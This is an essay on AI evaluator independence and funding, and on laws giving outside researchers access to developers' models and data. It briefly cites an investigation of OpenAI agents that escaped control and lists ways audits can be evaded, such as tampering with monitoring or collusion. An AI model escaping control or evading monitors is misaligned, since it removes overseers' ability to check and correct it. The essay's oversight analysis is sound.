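Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and builds tools for studying them, gets much of its money from people who work for developers. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 6% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32% from those of Anthropic employees, all as unconditional donations. None came from the companies themselves. The policy allows paid evaluations, but Transluce had done none by November 2026.

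*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that in other industries, an auditor's independence is typically in question once one client supplies 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Transluce reports that Anthropic's employees supply 32% of its revenue, more than twice the higher figure. Unlike a client, these employees can't cancel a contract together. But much of their wealth probably depends on Anthropic's share price, so a report that hurt the company could also hurt them. The number of donors matters too, since one person giving the full 32% would have far more influence than a hundred people giving it between them, but Transluce doesn't publish that number.

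The 38% may also understate the connection. Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. A donor who left Anthropic last year and kept all her shares would not be counted in the 38%. Transluce has stricter rules for its own people, who may not evaluate a developer if they work for it or have a significant financial interest in it, directly or through a spouse or dependant.

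METR accepts free use of developers' models but no payment for its assessments. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of credits to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. This was a large contribution compared with the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate a basic audit costs in total, although credits can't be used to pay salaries.

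METR's need for access to companies is a more serious weakness than its income. It had taken no fee, but in a footnote to the same report it wrote that it depends on good working relationships with companies and worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future. It said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. Few organisations admit this sort of influence so plainly, but METR stands by its conclusions.

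Redwood Research's chief scientist worked under contract to METR. Redwood had received more than $9.4 million from Coefficient by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Redwood Research*, and later received a further $36.6 million grant from it. If Coefficient's ties to Anthropic affected an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, they would more likely have made Redwood harsher than kinder.

The terms of the investigation mattered more than anyone's income. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine the period from 26 June to 13 July, and excluded its own investigation and its plans for preventing a repeat. It could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) points out that the company had missed several chances to notice what its agents were doing, beginning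 in late May, a month before the period under examination.

In OpenAI's defence, it didn't have to invite anyone. It planned a two-day visit, then invited the investigators back twice and gave them more transcripts after they said their data was incomplete. But a reader in an online discussion of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, thought OpenAI was taking credit for an independent investigation conducted on very restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and a law requiring it if companies would not agree.

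### Rules for evaluators, and how OpenAI's agreements compare

In December 2025 Transluce, METR and six other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. The Forum's first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. The developer must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances, and payment must not depend on the results. Evaluators choose their own methods, publish a policy on conflicts of interest and disclose any that are relevant to the evaluation. A checklist accompanies the published results.

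The Forum went further in September 2026, after the heads of several frontier developers promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with five demands:

- Evaluators should have full editorial control. Developers should not own or govern them, or do other significant business with them.
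- Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their findings and evidence and speak directly to the company's board. Redactions should have a time limit and protect only things like trade secrets, privacy and security.
- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding should survive such findings.
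- Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, except to customers' sensitive data.

The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Joy Buolamwini, who is best known for exposing racial bias in facial recognition. Their shared support suggests that people who disagree about which harms matter most can still agree on how to investigate them.

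Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed all four choices but concluded that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. OpenAI offered the evaluators "some of the same internal resources" that its own researchers use.

Apollo, which specialises in tests for deception, has the clearest published terms. Six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to cut confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can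 report the refusal, but that may be all it can publish when an employee describes a problem that left no written record.

METR can set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thought looked a lot like contract work. Goodfire had reportedly turned down a takeover offer from OpenAI worth more than $5 billion. Its research may be excellent, but the letter's condition about other business with the developer is meant for arrangements like this one.

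OpenAI also chose all four evaluators. The letter doesn't prevent this, so a company could still select among honest evaluators, as the drug companies did among cardiologists.

### Bak-Coleman's objection

Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the earlier work on "industrial distraction" in technology research, thinks such rules make organisations look independent when they aren't. AEF-1 includes a question about whether any evaluation staff work "simultaneously" for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

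He found that METR's checklist for its Anthropic study correctly recorded no simultaneous employment, but readers had to look elsewhere in METR's disclosures to learn that one team member had talked with the company about a job. He also found that the checklist for a METR report evaluating OpenAI omitted Tom Cunningham's recent job there. Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI after complaining that his team was acting as the company's advocate, then joined METR and worked on the report. Readers need to know about such a job, even though a former employee with a grievance may be harder on the company.

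AEF-1 forbids developers from controlling their evaluators but leaves another gap by not expressly forbidding control by a developer's rival. Evaluators must, however, disclose a rival's shareholding. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, nineteen months before OpenAI chose Goodfire as an evaluator. Nothing public indicates that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

Better questions on a form could fix these problems, but Bak-Coleman's more basic complaint is about where the money comes from. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities pay for evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman doubts that routing the money through a nonprofit removes the influence, and asks whether anyone would trust evaluators of oil or tobacco companies who were funded this way.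 He thinks the whole arrangement fails a test from METR's own policy, which tells staff to consider whether a reasonable outsider who knew of a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

Having several funders does not necessarily solve the problem, because they can be less varied than they look. FAR.AI, a research group whose chief executive signed the Forum's letter, raised more than $30 million in 2025. Its principal supporters included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The fortunes behind those three belong to Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn, who all took part in Anthropic's first investment round in 2021. Those investments don't establish what each man owns now, and Moskovitz has moved his stake into a nonprofit.

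Bak-Coleman expects the reply that donors have given up their stakes and former employees have sold their shares. He considers this irrelevant because he is criticising the structure, not anyone's motives. A better reply is that METR publicly called Anthropic's case against misalignment inadequate, which a front organisation would hardly have done. Many of these evaluators also exist because their founders feared AI before there was money in it. Excluding everyone with a tie to the industry would leave very few people who could do the work, since Brundage and colleagues put the specialist workforce at only a few hundred.

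This reply is convincing about the findings that evaluators publish. It is much weaker about the questions they never ask, because a shared outlook or a wish to keep access could keep them from asking without leaving any evidence. It also doesn't answer Bak-Coleman's point about legitimacy, since people who distrust the industry have no particular reason to trust its donors. When evaluators publish their evidence, readers don't have to trust them as much, and an evaluator with an unrelated source of money could check what that evidence doesn't cover.

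### Four levels of assurance

Readers also need to know how much an audit could have discovered. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far a reader can rely on an audit's conclusion. The level depends on time, independence and the auditor's knowledge of the whole company, as well as on access to a model. The access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed instead describe what evaluators receive.

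| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What could still escape them | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | Several versions of a model through its public-style interface, with limited internal information | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between written policy and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Part of a model's internals, samples of logs, records of how the company divides its computing power, staff from several departments | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
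| AAL-3 | Years | All models, and any system, process or decision | Tampering with the auditors' monitoring; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The above, plus checks of the hardware and surprise inspections by separate teams | New methods of evasion; chips compromised before delivery | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, an auditor could repeat the company's tests and confirm that managers had followed their release rules. The auditor would also see the records of computing power that could have answered METR's abandoned question about Anthropic's spending on safety. AAL-4 is meant for situations in which each side assumes that the other will try to cheat, such as checking an agreement between the United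 States and China.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level anyone had achieved. They recommended AAL-2 as the next goal for the most advanced developers and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. They called their cost estimates very uncertain. Many of them work for organisations that would carry out the audits, including METR, Transluce and Apollo, so they have an interest in demand for audits.

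The higher levels have stricter rules on independence. AAL-2 adds waiting periods for people who move between auditor and company, and at AAL-3 an auditor may not depend on any one client for its revenue. But a higher level can also make an auditor less independent, because a team that spends years inside one company makes friends there and comes to see problems as the company's staff do. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recommend moving assessors to another company after a set period. With so few qualified people and so few frontier developers, each rotation would also lose knowledge that is hard to replace.

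### Who pays, and who can stop paying

Under arm's-length funding, the people who pay for research don't choose the topics, the researchers or what gets published. The simplest alternative, in which each developer hires its own auditor, has a bad history. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, an energy company, while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of the fraud that later destroyed Enron.

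The best evidence that a different arrangement helps comes from a pollution experiment that the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire their own environmental auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when they were above it. For about half of 473 factories, the experiment assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, had other people recheck some of their readings and later rewarded accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report emissions as within the limit when they were over it, and the factories they visited cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things together, it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Chimney readings are also easier to recheck than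 tests of a company's unreleased model.

Proposals for AI differ most in who could end the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks the questions | Who can withdraw | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pool, such as the AI Assessment Fund | Frontier developers, perhaps with foundations | An independent nonprofit that also picks the assessors | Any contributor | The fund avoids work that would make a large contributor leave |
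| Federal clearinghouse with optional fees | Developers that join | A public body that sets standards and assigns auditors | Any developer, or Congress | The least careful developer never joins |
| Compulsory levy | Every developer that the law covers | Whoever the law names | Only the legislature | Companies lobby over the rate and over who runs the fund |
| Public grants | Taxpayers | Officials or panels of experts | Ministers or the legislature | A new government drops a subject |
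| Health Effects Institute | The US government and vehicle makers | A committee of independent scientists | Either sponsor | The committee keeps to questions that both sponsors can accept |

Koivula and Tlaie suggested that each leading company put 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into an AI Assessment Fund. Companies that spent between $19 billion and $100 billion a year would each contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. Even $10 million would pay for about ten audits at AAL-2.

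However, a charge based on capital spending would fall mainly on companies such as Google and Microsoft that buy their chips, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. Charging a percentage of all spending on computing power, whether owned or rented, would be fairer.

A pooled fund weakens each company's influence without removing it. An auditor that works for one developer loses all its fees if that developer leaves, whereas a fund with five equal contributors loses 20% of its income if one leaves. The fund's managers would still worry about a threat to leave, especially if the company's rivals might follow. Binding five-year commitments would help, as would an endowment that donors couldn't take back. If the endowment consisted of AI company shares, the fund would have to sell them to avoid having a stake in those companies.

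The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers, so that no developer could choose a lenient one. Companies that opted in would pay fees. The memo acknowledges that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so it gives the technical work to private auditors under government oversight. An administration could still pressure the body that assigns auditors in order to punish or protect a developer.

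Only a compulsory levy stops companies from cutting their contributions when they dislike a study. In April 2025, Britain replaced gambling operators' voluntary donations for research and treatment with a levy of between 0.1% and 1.1% of the money they keep after paying out winnings. A fifth of the proceeds goes to research through the country's public research funder. Gambling companies can still lobby for a lower rate, and funding for research on gambling harm now falls if people gamble less.

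Brundage and colleagues also mention insurers, who have good reason to want accurate assessments because they pay for mistakes. Insurers would probably be most interested in harms that lead to claims, such as a data breach. They would have less reason to pay for research on loneliness, or on a catastrophe too large for any insurer to cover.

Changing who pays doesn't by itself widen the research agenda. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public. An auditor usually checks claims that a company has already made. Brundage and colleagues list addiction to AI among the risks that audits should cover, but if a company has made no claim about emotional dependence and no standard exists, an auditor has little to check until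 someone pays for the basic research.

### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute in Boston was designed to study air pollution at arm's length from its sponsors. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry needed evidence about exhaust fumes, but neither trusted the other's scientists. They agreed to each provide half of the institute's core funding, and an independent board governs it. One committee of scientists selects the studies after hearing what the sponsors want to know, and a separate committee reviews the results. The institute publishes the results regardless of which sponsor they favor, and takes no position on what the law should be.

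The institute's best-known work settled a dispute over two large American studies from the 1990s, one of them from Harvard, that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. The government used the studies to justify stricter limits, and industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. The Harvard researchers had promised their subjects confidentiality, so they gave the data to the institute instead of publishing it. The institute hired an outside team to repeat the analysis, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the original findings. These findings supported rules that would cost industry a great deal, even though industry had provided half of the institute's funding.

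A similar institute for AI could let the psychologist submit her question about dependence, run her analysis on a developer's records and publish the totals without showing anyone the conversations. Its committee could also fund subjects that companies and existing foundations both pass over. Members could include chatbot users as well as researchers who study chatbots.

Balancing the sponsors would be harder in AI, though. Car makers and environmental officials wanted different things, and each would object if the other interfered. A government that buys AI for its armed forces may want the same secrecy as its suppliers. Adding a third sponsor, such as a group of foundations with no AI investments or several governments acting together, would make it harder for any two sponsors to quietly agree to leave out a subject.

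Access to data would be a bigger obstacle. Scientists can measure the air beside a road without asking a car company, and the Harvard team chose to hand over its files. But money alone would not oblige AI developers to share their users' conversations with an institute.

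## Laws that open research to outsiders

A legislature can require developers to share information that an institute could only request, and a few have started to. So far, most of their laws let officials or hired auditors, rather than researchers, see a company's records, and only for the dangers that lawmakers had in mind.

### Safe harbour for good-faith testing

A safe harbour protects researchers who test a product without the company's permission, but it doesn't give them any data. In 2024, *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, announced an open letter asking AI companies for this protection. Hundreds of people signed it.

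The proposal had a legal and a technical part. In the legal part, companies would promise not to sue researchers who acted in good faith and reported flaws responsibly. In the technical part, they would promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts, perhaps by letting universities or another independent body vouch for applicants. The promise about accounts probably matters more day to day, because a company can end a study by closing an account, without going to court.

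The letter was not binding, and companies have mostly adopted narrower versions of its proposals. In 2024 Anthropic invited selected researchers to look for jailbreaks for rewards, and in 2025 OpenAI ran a similar programme on biological risks, under a confidentiality agreement. American researchers also asked the US Copyright Office to exempt this kind of testing from the ban on bypassing digital locks. The Office refused in October 2024, largely because the obstacles they described came from companies' terms of service rather than the ban.

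### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains the closest thing to a general safe harbour. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

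The safety chapter covers the most capable models. A developer must have independent evaluators test such a model before release, unless it is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer can't find anyone qualified. After release, the developer must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must protect users' data, avoid endangering the public and follow the developer's procedure for disclosing flaws, which can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

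An outside laboratory could use these rules to study, for example, whether a model that refuses to help with cyberattacks becomes dangerous once its safeguards are removed. But the developer sets the criteria for admitting evaluators. The code also requires "appropriate" access without defining the term. Charnock and colleagues note that appropriate access may be "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative", and match these to their three access levels. Two companies could therefore offer very different access and both claim to comply.

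The code focuses on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and large-scale harmful manipulation of people. Developers must also consider other threats to public health, fundamental rights and society, but they have more say over which of these they address.

### Data under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers their strongest right to a technology company's internal data. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that she belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses her funding and can keep the data secure. She must also promise to publish her results free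 of charge. If she qualifies, the regulator requests the data on her behalf. The company can propose an alternative if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would create serious security problems or expose trade secrets, but the regulator decides whether to accept it.

The detailed rules for these requests took effect on 29 October 2025. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, children or mental well-being. A team could use Article 40 to study what a platform's algorithm shows teenagers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues thought companies had steered researchers away from this kind of question.

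It is less certain whether the right covers chatbots. The law defines a platform as a service that spreads users' content to the public, and a private conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit that well. One way around this is for the Commission to designate a chatbot as a search engine. OpenAI reported that about 120 million people in the EU used ChatGPT's search feature each month in the half-year to September 2025, far above the threshold. The Commission was still considering designation early in 2026. If it designated only the search feature, however, OpenAI could argue that users' personal conversations with the chatbot weren't covered.

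The other way is through chatbots built into platforms that the Commission has already designated. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding its chatbot, Grok, to the platform. A researcher could likewise treat the chatbot as part of the platform when requesting data. Companies may still resist. In December 2025, more than two years after X became obliged to give researchers access to public data, the Commission fined it €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

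### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report on each new model, including how far outside evaluators took part, but the law doesn't require them to give outsiders access. They must also tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days. From 2027 the state will publish anonymous summaries of these incidents, which researchers could compare with what companies said they would prevent.

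It does protect some insiders. A developer may not punish or silence employees who tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous channel for such reports. The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and it doesn't cover telling a journalist or a professor. An economist at a developer whose managers shelved a study of job losses would get no help from it. (In the EU, the general directive on whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.)

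SB 53 also set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that could serve university researchers. The group's report is due by January 2027, and the plan takes effect only if the legislature funds it. A public cluster would make it easier to retrain open-weight models or repeat a company's published experiment, but it would not give anyone a closed model's files.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and like that law it requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them and publish an annual report. Outsiders will mainly gain a second record of incidents to compare with California's.

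Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring independent audits in SB 315, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

### Three federal proposals

Congress has considered a national version of these audits since June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft called the Great American AI Act. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Anthropic then circulated its own draft, last edited on 29 September, which Politico published in October.

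| | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Licensed "independent verification organizations" | Licensed organisations for the very largest developers; any competent auditor with no financial stake for other large ones | Evaluators that register and certify themselves |
| Who licenses them | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A new under secretary in the Commerce Department | Nobody |
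| State laws | Overridden for three years | Overridden with no end date on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk | Overridden on the same subjects; states also may not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
| Status in December 2026 | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act | In committee | Never introduced; under revision |

The entries for the June draft come from Cybersecurity Dive and from Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also included whistleblower protections, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act includes neither whistleblower protections nor public computing.

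The FRONTIER Act would give licensed evaluators more access than any outside group has had so far. Very large developers, defined as those that took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, would have to give evaluators unredacted records and access to their systems and staff. The evaluators would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. Officials could review a redaction that looked too broad. A developer that withheld access would face a fine of up to $1 million a day, which is only about 0.5% of Anthropic's average daily revenue.

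Researchers without a licence would gain much less. They could read the redacted reports, but the bill exempts the full reports from freedom-of-information requests. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes any "lawful activity of the Federal Government", so evaluators would have no duty to examine lawful military uses of a model, however dangerous.

Anthropic's draft had weaker rules on who may evaluate models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that developers could pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators, and that a court asked to block a model would decide "without deference" to their findings. If courts don't have to defer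 to the findings, a company has less reason to pay for a careful evaluation. But Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security and on the risks of automated AI research. The draft would also have covered more models, since it set its computing threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, according to Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*.

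Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised changes to the company's draft bill. He said in a statement that the company wanted states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and that the draft already preserved their whistleblower laws (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). In December Dario Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text and that he had not read it himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he also conceded that the wording on state laws was too broad.

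Amodei's account makes it less likely that Anthropic deliberately set out to weaken oversight. But Anthropic still drafted its own rules on who evaluators could be, even though it expects to have them in its offices. Its record on legislation is also mixed. Amodei said the company had pushed for laws stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, but its own federal draft might have overridden some of them.

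### After the November elections

None of the federal proposals is law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. Bills that haven't passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January will lapse, so a member of the new Congress would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that strong legislation had become much more likely, but President Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Until a federal law passes, the state laws stand. Amodei expects the next few months to be intense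 and plans to lobby in person at state and federal level.

The FRONTIER Act's limits on state laws may matter as much to researchers as the new federal powers. The Act would stop states from requiring developers to open their models to outside assessors of catastrophic risk. Unless Congress passed a further law, a state legislature could not require such access for a university that the federal scheme excluded. States could still regulate subjects such as consumer protection and harm to children.

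### Could an outside team study emotional dependence?

Suppose the psychologist now has two colleagues and wants to learn how many users become dependent on a chatbot, who they are, and whether changing the chatbot would help them.

| Legal tool | What it would let the team do | Where the team would still be stuck |
|---|---|---|
| A general safe harbour | Run test accounts that pose as lonely users and record whether the chatbot discourages other friendships | Test accounts don't show how real people react |
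| EU code of practice | Perhaps test a model for manipulation, if the developer admits the team | Dependence is not one of the four main risks, and the code gives no right to users' conversations |
| Article 40 | Request records of use, because mental well-being is a listed risk | The chatbot must belong to a designated service |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Read safety frameworks and incident summaries | These concern catastrophes |
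| FRONTIER Act | Read redacted evaluations | The same, and only licensed evaluators see the evidence |

The American laws don't help the psychologist because of how they define harm. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations, none of them would count. The FRONTIER Act also requires the model to have helped with a weapon, escaped human control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision. A licensed evaluator could therefore have no reason to open the records the psychologist needs.

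California's separate law on companion chatbots, SB 243, comes closer. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These figures will provide some information about suicidal users, but none about people who have stopped seeing their friends.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act offers a researcher studying heavy chatbot use her best chance of getting data. She could ask a designated platform for the number and length of each user's chatbot sessions over a year, with names removed, and for automated classifications of what users talked about. From these she could estimate how many people use the chatbot heavily and whether their use keeps growing, without relying on volunteers. If she chose a stand-alone companion app with 5 million European users, she would have no such right and would have to ask people for their chat histories.

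She still couldn't tell from the records who was dependent. Someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours a day may be isolated or may be practising Spanish. She would have to survey some of the same people and match their answers to their accounts, as OpenAI did, and she would need their consent and the platform's help to do it. To find out whether a different chatbot would do less harm, she would need an experiment. Article 40 entitles her to data, but it doesn't require the company to change its product for half her participants.

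A state could fill much of this gap even if the FRONTIER Act passed. The bill would override state rules on audits and disclosure only where they concern catastrophic risk, so a state could probably still require companion chatbot companies to give vetted researchers data on dependence. The bill's clause on reporting "safety or security incidents" is worded more loosely, and a company might use it to challenge a duty to report harm to adults. Because the bill makes an explicit exception for minors, a law about teenagers would be the safest place to start.

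### Privacy, security and cost

The users whose conversations the psychologist wants never agreed to take part in her study. Article 40 deals with this partly by letting the regulator require a secure environment, in which researchers run their analysis and take away only the results. Totals would answer her first question, so nobody on her team would need to read a conversation. The lack of consent is a much stronger objection to a study that needs the text itself, and there it seems right to ask users first. But if all such requests were refused, the company would still be able to analyse the conversations with software, and it would be the only one able to do so.

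Security is a better reason to restrict access to a model's internals than to statistics about its users. Spies would have good reason to target an evaluator who could copy a frontier model's files. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the risk with methods from other industries, such as on-site reading rooms, accounts that expire and logs of who opened which file. Because these methods take up staff time, Charnock and colleagues suggest that each company appoint one person to deal with evaluators. Some in the industry remain unconvinced. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a warning that the audits and data-sharing in the June draft could put "trade secrets and private records" at risk. The FRONTIER Act lets developers impose confidentiality rules, and even limits on note-taking for some audits. Such limits protect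 secrets but make it harder to check an auditor's work.

The cost to small firms is a weaker objection to these particular laws. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte promises that the FRONTIER Act spares "smaller innovators", and the thresholds support this. The bill requires annual audits only of developers that, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. It may even exempt too much, because a laboratory that spent $5 billion on a powerful model but sold nothing would not meet both thresholds and would escape the audit. Article 40 also exempts small platforms, which leaves their users unstudied.

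### Evaluators who want to be hired again

Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft let the developer choose and pay its evaluator. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who predicted that without licences, auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Mowshowitz adds that an evaluator chosen by the company may be the government's only source of information from inside it.

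Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, expect licensing to create a profession of evaluators outside the developers, much as happened in financial auditing. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea. The threat of losing a licence can deter evaluators from hiding flaws, but how much depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose an evaluator expects to keep three clients for five years, each worth $4 million a year. If it reports a serious flaw, it might lose one client, or $20 million. If it hides the flaw and the government finds out, it could lose its licence and all three clients, or $60 million. On money alone, the evaluator would do better to report the flaw only if the chance of discovery were above one in three.

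The FRONTIER Act would raise those odds by letting the government order a further assessment at any time. It would also revoke the licence of an evaluator whose approved models turned out to be unsafe, unless the evaluator had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which gives evaluators a good reason to put warnings in writing. However, the bill would shield evaluators from almost all lawsuits, so injured people could rarely recover damages from a careless one. Assigning evaluators at random, as in the Gujarat experiment, would remove the wish to please a client more directly than any of these measures.

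Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time of each decision. Even an honest evaluator who arrives six months after a rushed release may find only the company's later explanation for it.

### Laws that steer research

Researchers study what they have data on, so a law that requires reports about some dangers will lead more of them to study those dangers. Within a few years there could be public records from California, New York and perhaps Washington of incidents involving loss of control and stolen models. A doctoral student could write a thesis using these records, but a student interested in dependence on AI would have no similar records and might reasonably choose to study loss of control or stolen models instead.

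The FRONTIER Act could shape research methods as well as topics. Evaluators would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage would be $1 billion, and a model with $2 billion in expected benefits might pass. This test would create demand for research on how to measure benefits, which developers would gladly support. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for licensing evaluators instead of fixing technical standards in law. Licensing leaves room for better methods, but officials would still have to approve each evaluator's plan, and students would learn the methods that officials approve.

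This is an argument for disclosure laws to cover more kinds of harm and to let researchers propose questions, as Article 40 does. It is not a good argument for less disclosure, because researchers with no records depend even more on what companies volunteer.

They would also need money to pursue them. Article 40 comes with no grants, so a university must pay for analysts and secure computers itself. CalCompute still needs a budget, and the fees in the FRONTIER Act would cover only the cost of registering developers. A company can pay an evaluator to meet a legal duty, but no law requires anyone to fund the psychologist's study. If the funders who can afford it don't regard dependence as a safety problem, she could gain the right to a platform's data but lack the money to use it.
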